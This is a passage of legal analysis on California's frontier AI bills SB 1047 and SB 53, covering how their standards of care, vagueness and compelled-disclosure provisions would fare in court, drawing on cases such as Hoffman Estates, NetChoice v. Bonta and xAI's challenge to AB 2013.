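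The problem is much worse when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a model might help someone to start a pandemic that kills a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, roughly in line with the figures American regulators use, the loss is $10 trillion. A set of safeguards would cost $100 million. Whether the company has to pay for them depends on how much of the risk they would remove:

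| Probability removed | Expected loss avoided | Does reasonable care require the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes, easily |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | No |

Competent experts could hold any of these views, and no practical test would show which was right. Each side's expert witness could therefore use the formula to reach the answer that side wanted. The highest estimate, if correct, could also justify precautions costing more than the model would ever earn, which would amount to a ban on releasing the model. The cost of precautions is uncertain too, because it includes the benefits that people lose when a company delays or withholds a useful model.

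SB 1047's factors would have helped with this problem by directing the court to things it could observe, though they did not define how much risk was too much. A judge may not be able to say whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, but can find out whether the company seriously tried to estimate it, whether it acted on the results, and whether its rivals did more.

Another option is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The court then doesn't need to estimate how likely the harm was, and the company has a reason to estimate it honestly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that nobody yet knew how to build highly reliable frontier systems. He concluded that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe even if the Attorney General could not prove that their safety plans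 had failed to provide reasonable assurance.

Strict liability has its own difficulty with enormous losses, since no company could pay $10 trillion. A developer that can lose at most $100 billion has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposed making punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, more widely available. The aim was for developers to face consequences for smaller accidents too, if those accidents suggested that a catastrophe had been reasonably likely.

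### Did the August change weaken the bill?

Several commentators thought that replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care weakened the standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" but still strongly supported the bill. Brookings judged that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more care and confidence, but that courts had hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care. It expected the change to produce less rigorous safety work and more legal certainty. Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, worried that companies worth billions or trillions of dollars "may make mincemeat of that standard" in court.

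Others saw little difference between the two standards. Kevin Werbach, who teaches at the Wharton School, wrote in *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* (2024) that they were "functionally identical". He accepted that a court could have read reasonable assurance as the stronger obligation, and welcomed the amendment because it prevented that reading. Calvin presented the change as a clarification, made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

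Supporters also stressed that the new standard was already law, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recorded as one of their main arguments. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that on liability the bill mostly clarified what was probably already true. He thought this was valuable because tort law cannot deter people who do not know that it applies to them.

This last argument does not show that the August change was harmless. If reasonable care only restates existing law and reasonable assurance required more, the amendment removed the extra requirement. Whether the change was harmless depends on whether Werbach is right that the two standards were equivalent.

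A company might use the best available tests to find out whether its model could help make a pathogen, and get inconclusive results. Its protocol would have been hard to defend under the June text, because the results did not justify a high level of confidence. Under the final text, the company could have argued that it had done everything a reasonable developer would do. Werbach's best reply would be that a reasonable developer does not release a model after inconclusive tests if the release could lead to a pandemic. A court that agreed would have required nearly as much under the final text as under the June text.

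But the Attorney General would have had to persuade the court of that, probably against expert witnesses who thought the risk was tiny. So the change did weaken the bill, mainly in cases where the evidence was thin, which may be the cases that matter most with frontier models.

The new limits on civil penalties probably mattered more. Brookings and a summary quoted by Marcus overstated the change by suggesting that the state could sue over negligent safety practices only after a disaster. As Mowshowitz recognized, the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction before one.

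The amendment did not satisfy critics who objected to any reasonableness standard. AEI's *California's SB 1047 moves closer to changing the AI landscape* called such standards "notoriously tricky to define".

### SB 53 and the duty that remains

SB 53 sets no standard of care. The statute, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, but does not specify how low catastrophic risk or how good the safeguards must be. The legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put this sentence among the law's findings, which impose no duties.

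SB 53 therefore holds a developer to its own framework. In the example of the company that could spend $1 million on monitoring or $5 million on a delay, the Attorney General could have argued under SB 1047 that leaving out the monitoring was a failure to take reasonable care. Under SB 53, leaving it out is a violation only if the company promised monitoring in its framework. If the company promised the delay instead, it must delay, even though the negligence calculation would not require it.

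The ordinary duty of care applies alongside SB 53. As Lawfare explains, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it. Victims who sue for compensation must prove that the developer was careless in building, storing or releasing the model and that this carelessness caused their harm. Causation may be hard to prove if a criminal used the model and could have used a rival's instead.

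SB 53 may make these lawsuits easier to win. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. If four large developers publish frameworks that call for a certain test and a fifth developer skips it, the victims' lawyers can show the jury those four frameworks.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argued that tort law will largely govern frontier development until governments regulate it more heavily in advance, but did not think this was good enough. A summary in The ALI Adviser called tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse", and noted that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence that the danger was foreseeable,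 which gives it a reason not to investigate. SB 1047 would have given developers a reason to investigate, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

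## Were the standards too vague?

AEI's complaint that reasonableness standards are hard to define is a policy argument. It becomes a constitutional argument only if the law is so unclear that enforcing it would deny a company due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees against the states. No court ruled on SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed it. Under Supreme Court precedent, the certificates under penalty of perjury were open to serious challenge, but the reasonable care standard probably would have survived.

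### How unclear a law may be

In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began to require a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". When the owner of the Flipside, a shop that sold records and jewellery as well as pipes and rolling papers, asked which goods this covered, the village's attorney advised clearing one section of the shop. The owner did, and then the shop sued. An appeals court struck down the ordinance as vague, but in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that decision.

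The Court drew on an earlier case, *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), for the two things a law must do. It must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and it must give police, judges and juries standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. How clear it has to be depends on the kind of law:

- Economic rules get a looser test, because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the law, and can often ask an agency what it means.
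- Courts tolerate more imprecision when the penalties are civil, because the consequences are less severe than a criminal conviction.
- A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can make up for some unclear wording.
- A stricter test applies if the law might inhibit free speech or another constitutional right. The Court called this "perhaps the most important factor".

The fines were only $10 to $500, but the village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal". The ordinance survived even the stricter test for criminal laws. The Flipside sold "roach clips", which the village's guidelines named, and displayed books about drugs next to its pipes, so it had plenty of warning that the ordinance covered its goods. The justices left harder cases, such as a paper clip next to a copy of *Rolling Stone*, to be decided if a prosecution raised them.

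In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Chicago, which had made it a crime to disobey a police order to move on. Officers could give that order to groups that stood around "with no apparent purpose" and included a suspected gang member. The lead opinion contrasted this law with the drug-paraphernalia ordinance in *Hoffman Estates*, which regulated businesses and partly depended on the seller's intent. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes the categories in *Hoffman Estates* as blunt. SB 1047's spring drafts fit those categories awkwardly because they regulated businesses but threatened the person who signed the certificate with prison.

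Even under the stricter test, a law does not have to be precise. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a law with an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from one that specifies no standard at all.

### The argument against SB 1047

Techdirt's *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* argued that reasonable care would leave developers in endless litigation over "ever-evolving standards of care and best practices". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said that vague requirements made the bill "impossible to navigate". These were mainly complaints about cost and uncertainty. As a constitutional argument, they would need three premises:

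1. Nobody has a settled method for telling whether a frontier model is safe.
2. "Reasonable" means what competent people in a field would do, so without a settled method it has no shared meaning.
3. A standard with no shared meaning cannot give fair notice.

In 2024, nobody had a settled method for finding out what models can do. Even Brookings, which defended the bill against its critics, wrote that best practices for doing so were still developing. But experts can disagree about the best test and still agree that a company should run one. A developer that did no testing for biological weapons, or left its weights on an unprotected server, could hardly have said that the science was too unsettled for it to know better.

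The premise about the meaning of "reasonable" is much weaker, because courts have never waited for an industry to settle its practices before applying negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale they could have avoided if they had received the weather forecast on working radios. Radio receivers were still fairly new, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still found the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts have judged cars, drugs and aircraft under the same standard while engineers were still learning how they failed.

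A critic could answer that tort law mostly compensates victims after an accident, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state act earlier. But until a model caused harm or an imminent threat, the state's main remedy under the final text was an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A company under such an order has better notice of its duties than most negligence defendants get.

A standard without a shared meaning may still give fair notice, depending on how much of the meaning is missing. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. SB 1047's undefined phrase "unreasonable risk" raised similar problems.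 However, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct, and SB 1047 would have applied its standard to an actual model and to what its developer had done.

### The best precedent for the critics

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) is more helpful to critics, and it binds federal trial courts in California. A trade association of technology companies had challenged a state law to protect children online. The law barred businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew or had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. It allowed some other uses only for a compelling reason in "the best interests of children". Although the penalties were civil, up to $7,500 per child, the court upheld a preliminary injunction against these provisions because they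 were probably too vague.

California had argued that "best interests" has a well-established meaning in family law. The judges replied that a family court applies the phrase to one child, using a detailed record of that child's life, while the statute required companies to apply it in advance to every child who might use a service. The knowledge requirement did not resolve the vagueness either, because a company cannot know that it is causing material detriment if nobody has explained whether lost sleep or hurt feelings count.

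The same reasoning seems less likely to have defeated SB 1047, which described the harm much more concretely. A company may struggle to estimate the chance that its model will help someone build a nerve agent, but it knows that a nerve agent counts. The phrases "mass casualties" and "other grave harms" of comparable severity were less clear, though neither comes close to covering minor harms such as hurt feelings. The bill also required "reasonable care", and negligence law already expects people to think in advance about risks to large numbers of strangers, as a bridge designer must. A critic would still say that the bill took this standard from ordinary accidents and applied it to a technology with no comparable record.

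### Comparing the four wordings

The vagueness doctrine applies differently to SB 1047's successive standards than to SB 53's duty to follow a framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the maximum penalty under SB 53.

| Wording | Main penalty | Must the state prove knowledge? | What is hardest to know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination under penalty of perjury | Prison for the officer who signed | Yes | How close to a hazardous capability is too close |
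| Reasonable assurance | Civil penalties for the company | No | How much evidence is enough |
| Reasonable care | Civil penalties, usually only after harm or an imminent threat | No | Which precautions a court will expect |
| Comply with your own framework | Civil penalties of up to $1 million | No | What the company's own promises require |

The determination under penalty of perjury was the most open to a vagueness challenge. It carried a criminal penalty and regulated what an officer said, which are both reasons to apply a stricter test. Its wording was also the least clear, because the bill gave no way to measure whether a model would "come close" to a hazardous capability.

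The state's best defence would have been that perjury requires actual knowledge, which is harder to prove than the "reason to know" in *NetChoice*. But under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a knowledge requirement does not fix a vague law when what a person must know is itself unclear. If two competent chemists disagree about whether a model has come close, it is hard to say what an officer who read both reports "knew".

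The June draft was probably the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because it required every developer of a covered model to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Under the April draft, a developer could at least choose not to claim the exemption. A court reviewing the June draft might still have struck down only the criminal penalty and left the civil duties in place.

Reasonable assurance was safer from a vagueness challenge, because the penalties for failing to provide it were civil and fell on the company. Under the July text, developers had to send their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division (Foley & Lardner, *California Dreamin'*, 2024). A regulator that reads the protocols and publishes guidance can make a standard clearer over time, which counts in a law's favour under *Hoffman Estates*.

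"Reasonable assurance" was open to challenge because it came from auditing, which has detailed standards of evidence that model testing lacked. A court might have treated it as the Ninth Circuit treated "best interests", as a term that loses much of its meaning outside its own field. But the children's law also required businesses to estimate users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks". The trial judge did not find that wording likely to be vague, and it is fairly close to "reasonable assurance".

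Of SB 1047's three standards, reasonable care was the least open to the charge of vagueness, because it had the longest history in the courts and the final text added factors for judging it. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) notes that each developer's protocol also had to specify how the developer would meet the duty. A company would therefore have had to interpret the duty early, although a court could later have found its interpretation inadequate.

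xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has attacked the phrase in another state. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that xAI's suit listed "reasonable care" among the terms that Colorado's law had failed to define adequately. According to HR Dive, the court then granted a joint motion to pause enforcement while Colorado wrote rules for the law or replaced it. The pause postponed any test of the argument. Colorado's law also targeted discrimination by AI systems, where people disagree about what counts as the harm, so a ruling against it would not necessarily have carried over to SB 1047.

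### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A federal judge in California has considered a vagueness claim against a different AI law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve listed topics. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that the law was vague both on its face and as applied to the company. xAI said it did not know whether its summary had to be "100 words or 100 pages". It also said that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a company could cover all twelve topics and still disclose too little, because the summary was "not limited to" them. The law referred in one place to data used to train a model and in another to data used to develop it, which xAI said was a much larger category.

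Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI was unlikely to succeed on vagueness or on its separate free-speech claim. In extracts from the order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasoned that even if "high-level summary" was unclear alone, the statute followed it with a precise list of topics. He found that an incomplete list was probably enough, because Ninth Circuit precedent did not require a statute to list any factors. He also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

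Judge Bernal treated the claim as a challenge to the law as applied to xAI, although the motion also challenged the law on its face. This mattered because xAI had asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers but had not alleged that it used any. He put off deciding the distinction between training and development data until there was evidence of how the industry uses the terms.

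The ruling was provisional and came eight days before the appeals court decided *NetChoice*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that xAI argued its appeal on 18 November and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. *NetChoice* does not obviously help xAI, because listing data sources does not require a company to decide what is good for children.

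Bernal's reasoning would also help SB 53. The statute lists ten subjects for a framework but doesn't say how much detail each needs, so a company could ask the same question about 100 words or 100 pages. The list of subjects probably makes that duty clear enough. However, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, expect the appeal to affect how courts judge other AI transparency laws. A decision that treats such disclosures as strongly protected speech would also call for a stricter vagueness test.

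### When the company writes the standard

The duty to follow a published framework is the hardest of the four to attack as vague. The law simply requires a company to follow its framework, and the company chooses the commitments in it. A company that finds its own framework unclear can amend it, so it would have trouble convincing a judge that the state had failed to warn it what the law required.

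SB 53 still contains some evaluative language. For example, developers must judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The ban on misleading statements is more open to challenge because it regulates speech directly. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded an amendment that exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects companies that make honest, sensible mistakes, but it also brings the word "reasonable" back into the law.

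Most of the uncertainty, however, is now in the frameworks. If one company promises to withhold any model that helps novices complete more than half the steps of a specified laboratory task, an investigator can check the test results against that promise. If another company promises "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk", the Attorney General has to prove that its safeguards were inappropriate. Both sides will need expert witnesses, much as they would have under SB 1047's reasonable care standard.

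A company that misjudged what was reasonable under SB 1047 would have risked an injunction or a penalty, but under SB 53 a company can reduce its risk by making vague promises, because the state will find it harder to prove a violation. The constitutional vagueness doctrine does little about this, since it protects companies from unclear laws but doesn't similarly protect the public from unclear company policies. OpenAI has already defended its conduct by calling the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

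## Compelled speech and the two designs

A clear law can still violate the First Amendment if it makes a company say things that the company has a right to keep to itself. Both of Wiener's bills compelled speech, SB 1047 through its yearly statement of compliance and SB 53 through its published frameworks and risk assessments. SB 1047's standards of conduct did not raise this problem, because a company can take reasonable care or hold back a dangerous model without saying anything.

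### Three levels of review

How much a court demands of the state depends on what the law makes people say. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three levels of review.

Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate the content of speech. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so it loses if it could have reached its goal while interfering less with speech. Laws rarely survive this test. In *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a California law that protected workers who skipped their employer's meetings about politics or religion, and left the law blocked. That law restricted speech rather than compelling it, but the test is the same.

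The intermediate scrutiny that courts apply to commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that encouraged people to use more power. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it, but struck the ban down as more extensive than necessary because it also covered advertisements for devices that save energy.

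The most lenient level of review comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to disclose those possible costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this standard.

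A company challenging a disclosure law therefore tries to show that the speech is not commercial or, failing that, that it is controversial. Speech that proposes a sale is clearly commercial. For other speech, courts often ask whether it promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, but they disagree about how far the category extends. Some judges would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, although this is still a minority view.

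Some compelled disclosures face an even easier test. The digital-rights group CDT (2025) puts disclosures about regulated conduct under rational basis review, which requires only a rational relationship to a legitimate interest unrelated to speech. For example, a tax return requires people to report their income, but the government's purpose is to collect the tax.

### Abortion notices, mobile phones and weedkiller

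Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which pregnancy centres that opposed abortion challenged a California law. The law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortions, and required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence.

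The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against both requirements. *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the centre's own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The second notice failed even if *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and a centre with a two-word billboard would have had to add a 29-word government statement. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

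*CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) concerned a city ordinance requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the ordinance. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *NIFLA*, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. The majority held that *Zauderer* covers disclosures that protect health as well as those that prevent deception. Although scientists disagreed about whether the radio waves did any harm, the majority found that the warning was literally true and did not "force cell phone retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy".

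Courts later gave more weight to scientific disagreement. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite decisions against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency thought it was not likely to cause cancer. A state that wants AI developers to describe catastrophic risk has a similar difficulty, since experts disagree about that risk at least as widely.

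### Two rulings in SB 1047's last weeks

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was in the Assembly, the Ninth Circuit heard two challenges to California technology laws on the same day. *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, reported that the judges doubted whether the lower court had used the right test for striking down a whole law. But according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on 9th Circuit Court of Appeals Hearings*, the judges appeared to think that the risk reports required by the state's children's code violated the First Amendment.

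The court decided *NetChoice v. Bonta* on 16 August 2024, a day after Wiener announced the last big amendments to SB 1047. The vagueness ruling of 2026 came from a later stage of the same case. The challenged law required a business to take two steps before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. It had to write a report identifying how the service might harm them, including through harmful content, and then make a timed plan to reduce the risk. The business did not have to publish the report, but had to give it to the Attorney General on request.

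The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked. It held that making businesses "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content did not regulate commercial speech, and that the requirement turned businesses into censors for the state. The court said California could have tried incentives or public education instead. The state pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the judges saw no reason why this would exempt them from the First Amendment.

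*X Corp. v. Bonta* followed on 4 September, six days after the legislature passed SB 1047 and while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. The case concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to disclose whether their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and to supply any definitions they had. The state would publish the reports.

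The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The appeals court held that the category reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and ruled that they were probably unconstitutional. A company that has to explain what it counts as racism is giving its opinion on a highly disputed political question. But the panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. That suggestion later became the most useful part of the ruling for defenders of SB 53.

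Twenty-five days after that decision, Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The August ruling could not have prompted the amendments, which were announced the day before it, although anyone who followed the July hearing could have predicted the ruling.

### The training-data law

xAI's suit over AB 2013 is the first to apply these rules to an AI company's disclosures. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI filed it on 29 December 2025. The next day it published some of the information the law required. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that this partial compliance helped xAI get into court. The company plainly did not want to disclose any more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, so it faced a credible threat.

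xAI argued that the law discriminated by viewpoint because its real aim was to root out bias in training data, and quoted a Senate analysis in support. Judge Bernal replied that the passage came from a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the law asked about bias. The requirements listed by The Volokh Conspiracy are mostly dry, such as when the developer collected its data and whether it cleaned them. Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they helped people to compare AI models on the market.

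The judge was also inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. But the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising, so he used the *Central Hudson* test. He found it too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He nevertheless warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

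On appeal, xAI has focused on the state's reasons for the law. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its argument that California had offered only "consumer curiosity", which even the trial judge thought insufficient. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's answer that transparency for the public was an important interest. One outside brief, filed in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against governments, also took California's side. In its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, legal fellow Stephany Kim argued that AI companies should not decide what the public gets to know about their systems. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by late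 November 2026.

### The climate-risk ruling

The closest analogue to SB 53 is a pair of California climate laws that Newsom signed in 2023. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that Wiener wrote one of them, SB 253. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million, the same figure as in SB 53, to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them.

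On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California enforce part of SB 253 and found SB 261 probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describe the reasoning.

The court treated a company's report of its own emissions, and of emissions from the energy it buys, as commercial speech. It compared the report to a product warning for investors, since high emissions may signal lower returns. No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that such reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. The court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

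SB 253 also required companies to report emissions from their suppliers, customers and others in their value chain. The panel held that these reports were not commercial speech because they concerned other people's conduct. The requirement probably failed strict scrutiny because companies would often have had to rely on rough estimates and the link to investors' decisions was too weak.

SB 261 did worst in court. It would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court regarded these predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, which companies had to express within a framework set by the state. California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead, or regulated emissions directly. Gibson Dunn, which represented the challengers,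 had complained that the law prescribed an outside body's reporting template and applied even to companies that had never spoken publicly about the climate.

The ruling concerns only whether California can enforce the laws while the case continues. WilmerHale expected further review. The trial court also has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the rule on value-chain emissions.

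### Applying the rules to SB 1047

The spring drafts let a developer certify that a model had no hazardous capability. Such a certificate mixes fact and opinion. A developer can state as fact that a team of chemists failed to get instructions for a nerve agent out of the model, but the claim that nobody else will succeed is a prediction, which the certificate had to express in terms the state had defined. The certificate was also not obviously commercial speech, because the developer addressed it to a state office, although a company with a certificate would no doubt have mentioned it to customers.

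That combination could have led a court to apply strict scrutiny. California would have answered that a developer could take the precautions instead of claiming the exemption, much as a taxpayer who does not want to describe a home office can skip the deduction. This is a good answer unless the precautions were so expensive that developers had no real choice.

The final text of SB 1047 required companies to file a statement of compliance. Much of the statement was factual, including whether the company had followed the law and how the officer had checked. California could have defended the requirement as disclosure about regulated conduct, a category that CDT puts under rational basis review. The bill would have regulated conduct, and the filing would have helped the Attorney General enforce its rules, much as Sarbanes-Oxley certificates help enforce the rules on company accounts.

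The officer also had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the chance that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. Much like the children's risk report, this assessment required a business to identify dangers in its own product, using categories chosen by the state, for the Attorney General to read. After *NetChoice*, California could not have avoided First Amendment scrutiny by keeping the statements confidential.

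The children's code made companies judge material that was mostly lawful speech by other people, which is why the court worried about censorship. SB 1047 instead required them to assess the risk of weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A court might have found that difference decisive, or it might have blocked the assessment and kept the factual parts of the statement.

### Applying the rules to SB 53

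In a frontier AI framework, a large developer mostly describes its own policies. For example, a statement that it tests whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release is a factual claim about its operations. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover but does not dictate what the developer says about them. The framework is probably commercial speech under Judge Bernal's reasoning, since business customers and investors may use it to compare developers. But this is less certain than with training data, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers.

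The framework also involves some opinion. A developer has to describe how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which implies that the risk is worth assessing. SB 1047's final text, which would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, was open to the same objection.

The risk assessment is harder to defend. SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A summary might report that volunteers using the model planned a dangerous experiment no better than volunteers using a search engine. That is a historical fact, like last year's emissions. If the summary also concludes that the model poses little risk of a catastrophe, that conclusion is a prediction about criminals, safeguards and future misuse, which looks more like the reports under SB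 261.

| Disclosure | Fact or opinion? | Commercial speech? | Whose framing? | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of safety (SB 1047, spring drafts) | A prediction based on test results | Doubtful | The state's definition of a hazardous capability | *NetChoice* (2024), though filing was optional |
| Statement of compliance (SB 1047, final text) | Facts about compliance and an assessment of possible harm | Doubtful | The state's definition of critical harm | *NetChoice* (2024) |
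| Published framework (SB 53) | Mostly facts about company policy | Probably | The company's, within the state's list of topics | *X Corp.*, on existing policies |
| Published risk assessment (SB 53) | Test results and predictions | Uncertain | The company's method, with the state's definition of catastrophic risk | *Sanchez*, on SB 261 |

### Why SB 53 might be safer

SB 53's defenders can cite the panel's suggestion in *X Corp.* that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made publication compulsory. These companies had also discussed catastrophic risk in public for years, while SB 261 would have forced some companies to discuss the climate for the first time.

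SB 53 also lets a developer choose its own words, whereas in *NIFLA* California wrote the notice and required its opponents to post it. A developer that thinks the danger of AI-made pathogens is exaggerated can say so in its framework, as long as it also describes how it assesses that danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements and not to make businesses adopt the government's view of a contested issue. SB 53 follows this advice better than AB 587 did.

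California also has stronger reasons for SB 53 than for AB 2013. Preventing mass casualties is plainly a substantial interest, whereas xAI can at least argue that AB 2013 serves only curiosity. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI made this point about a different constitutional claim, that forced disclosure takes a company's property, but redaction also makes it harder to call the disclosure unduly burdensome.

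Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. The state could therefore argue that the law regulates conduct and that publication lets outsiders check whether the company has complied. The same argument would have helped defend the statement of compliance under SB 1047, but it is weaker for SB 53 because the state has not set the standard of conduct.

### Why it might not be

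Letting companies write the content has not been enough to protect other laws in court. AB 587 did not tell X how to define racism, and SB 261 would have let companies write their own reports. In both cases, the Ninth Circuit objected that the state had chosen the questions and that an honest answer would reveal the company's opinion on a contested matter.

Some researchers consider catastrophic risk from AI one of the most urgent problems in the world, and others think it a distraction. A developer that thinks it a distraction still has to publish a document organised around the state's definition of the risk. *CTIA* suggests that a scientific dispute like this is tolerable if the disclosure itself is accurate. The glyphosate ruling suggests the opposite, and a challenger would add that AI safety has become a political issue in a way that phone radiation never was.

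A challenger could also cite the ruling on value-chain emissions. The Ninth Circuit held that a report on other people's conduct is not commercial speech, and many of the catastrophes SB 53 covers would involve a criminal using a developer's model. California would reply that the developer is reporting on its own model and safeguards. I find that reply more convincing for test results than for predictions of misuse.

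A developer might go further and argue that a model's answers are speech. A report on whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen would then be a report on harmful content, as in *NetChoice*. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. Even if it is, detailed help with mass murder is much less sympathetic than the lawful material at issue in the children's code.

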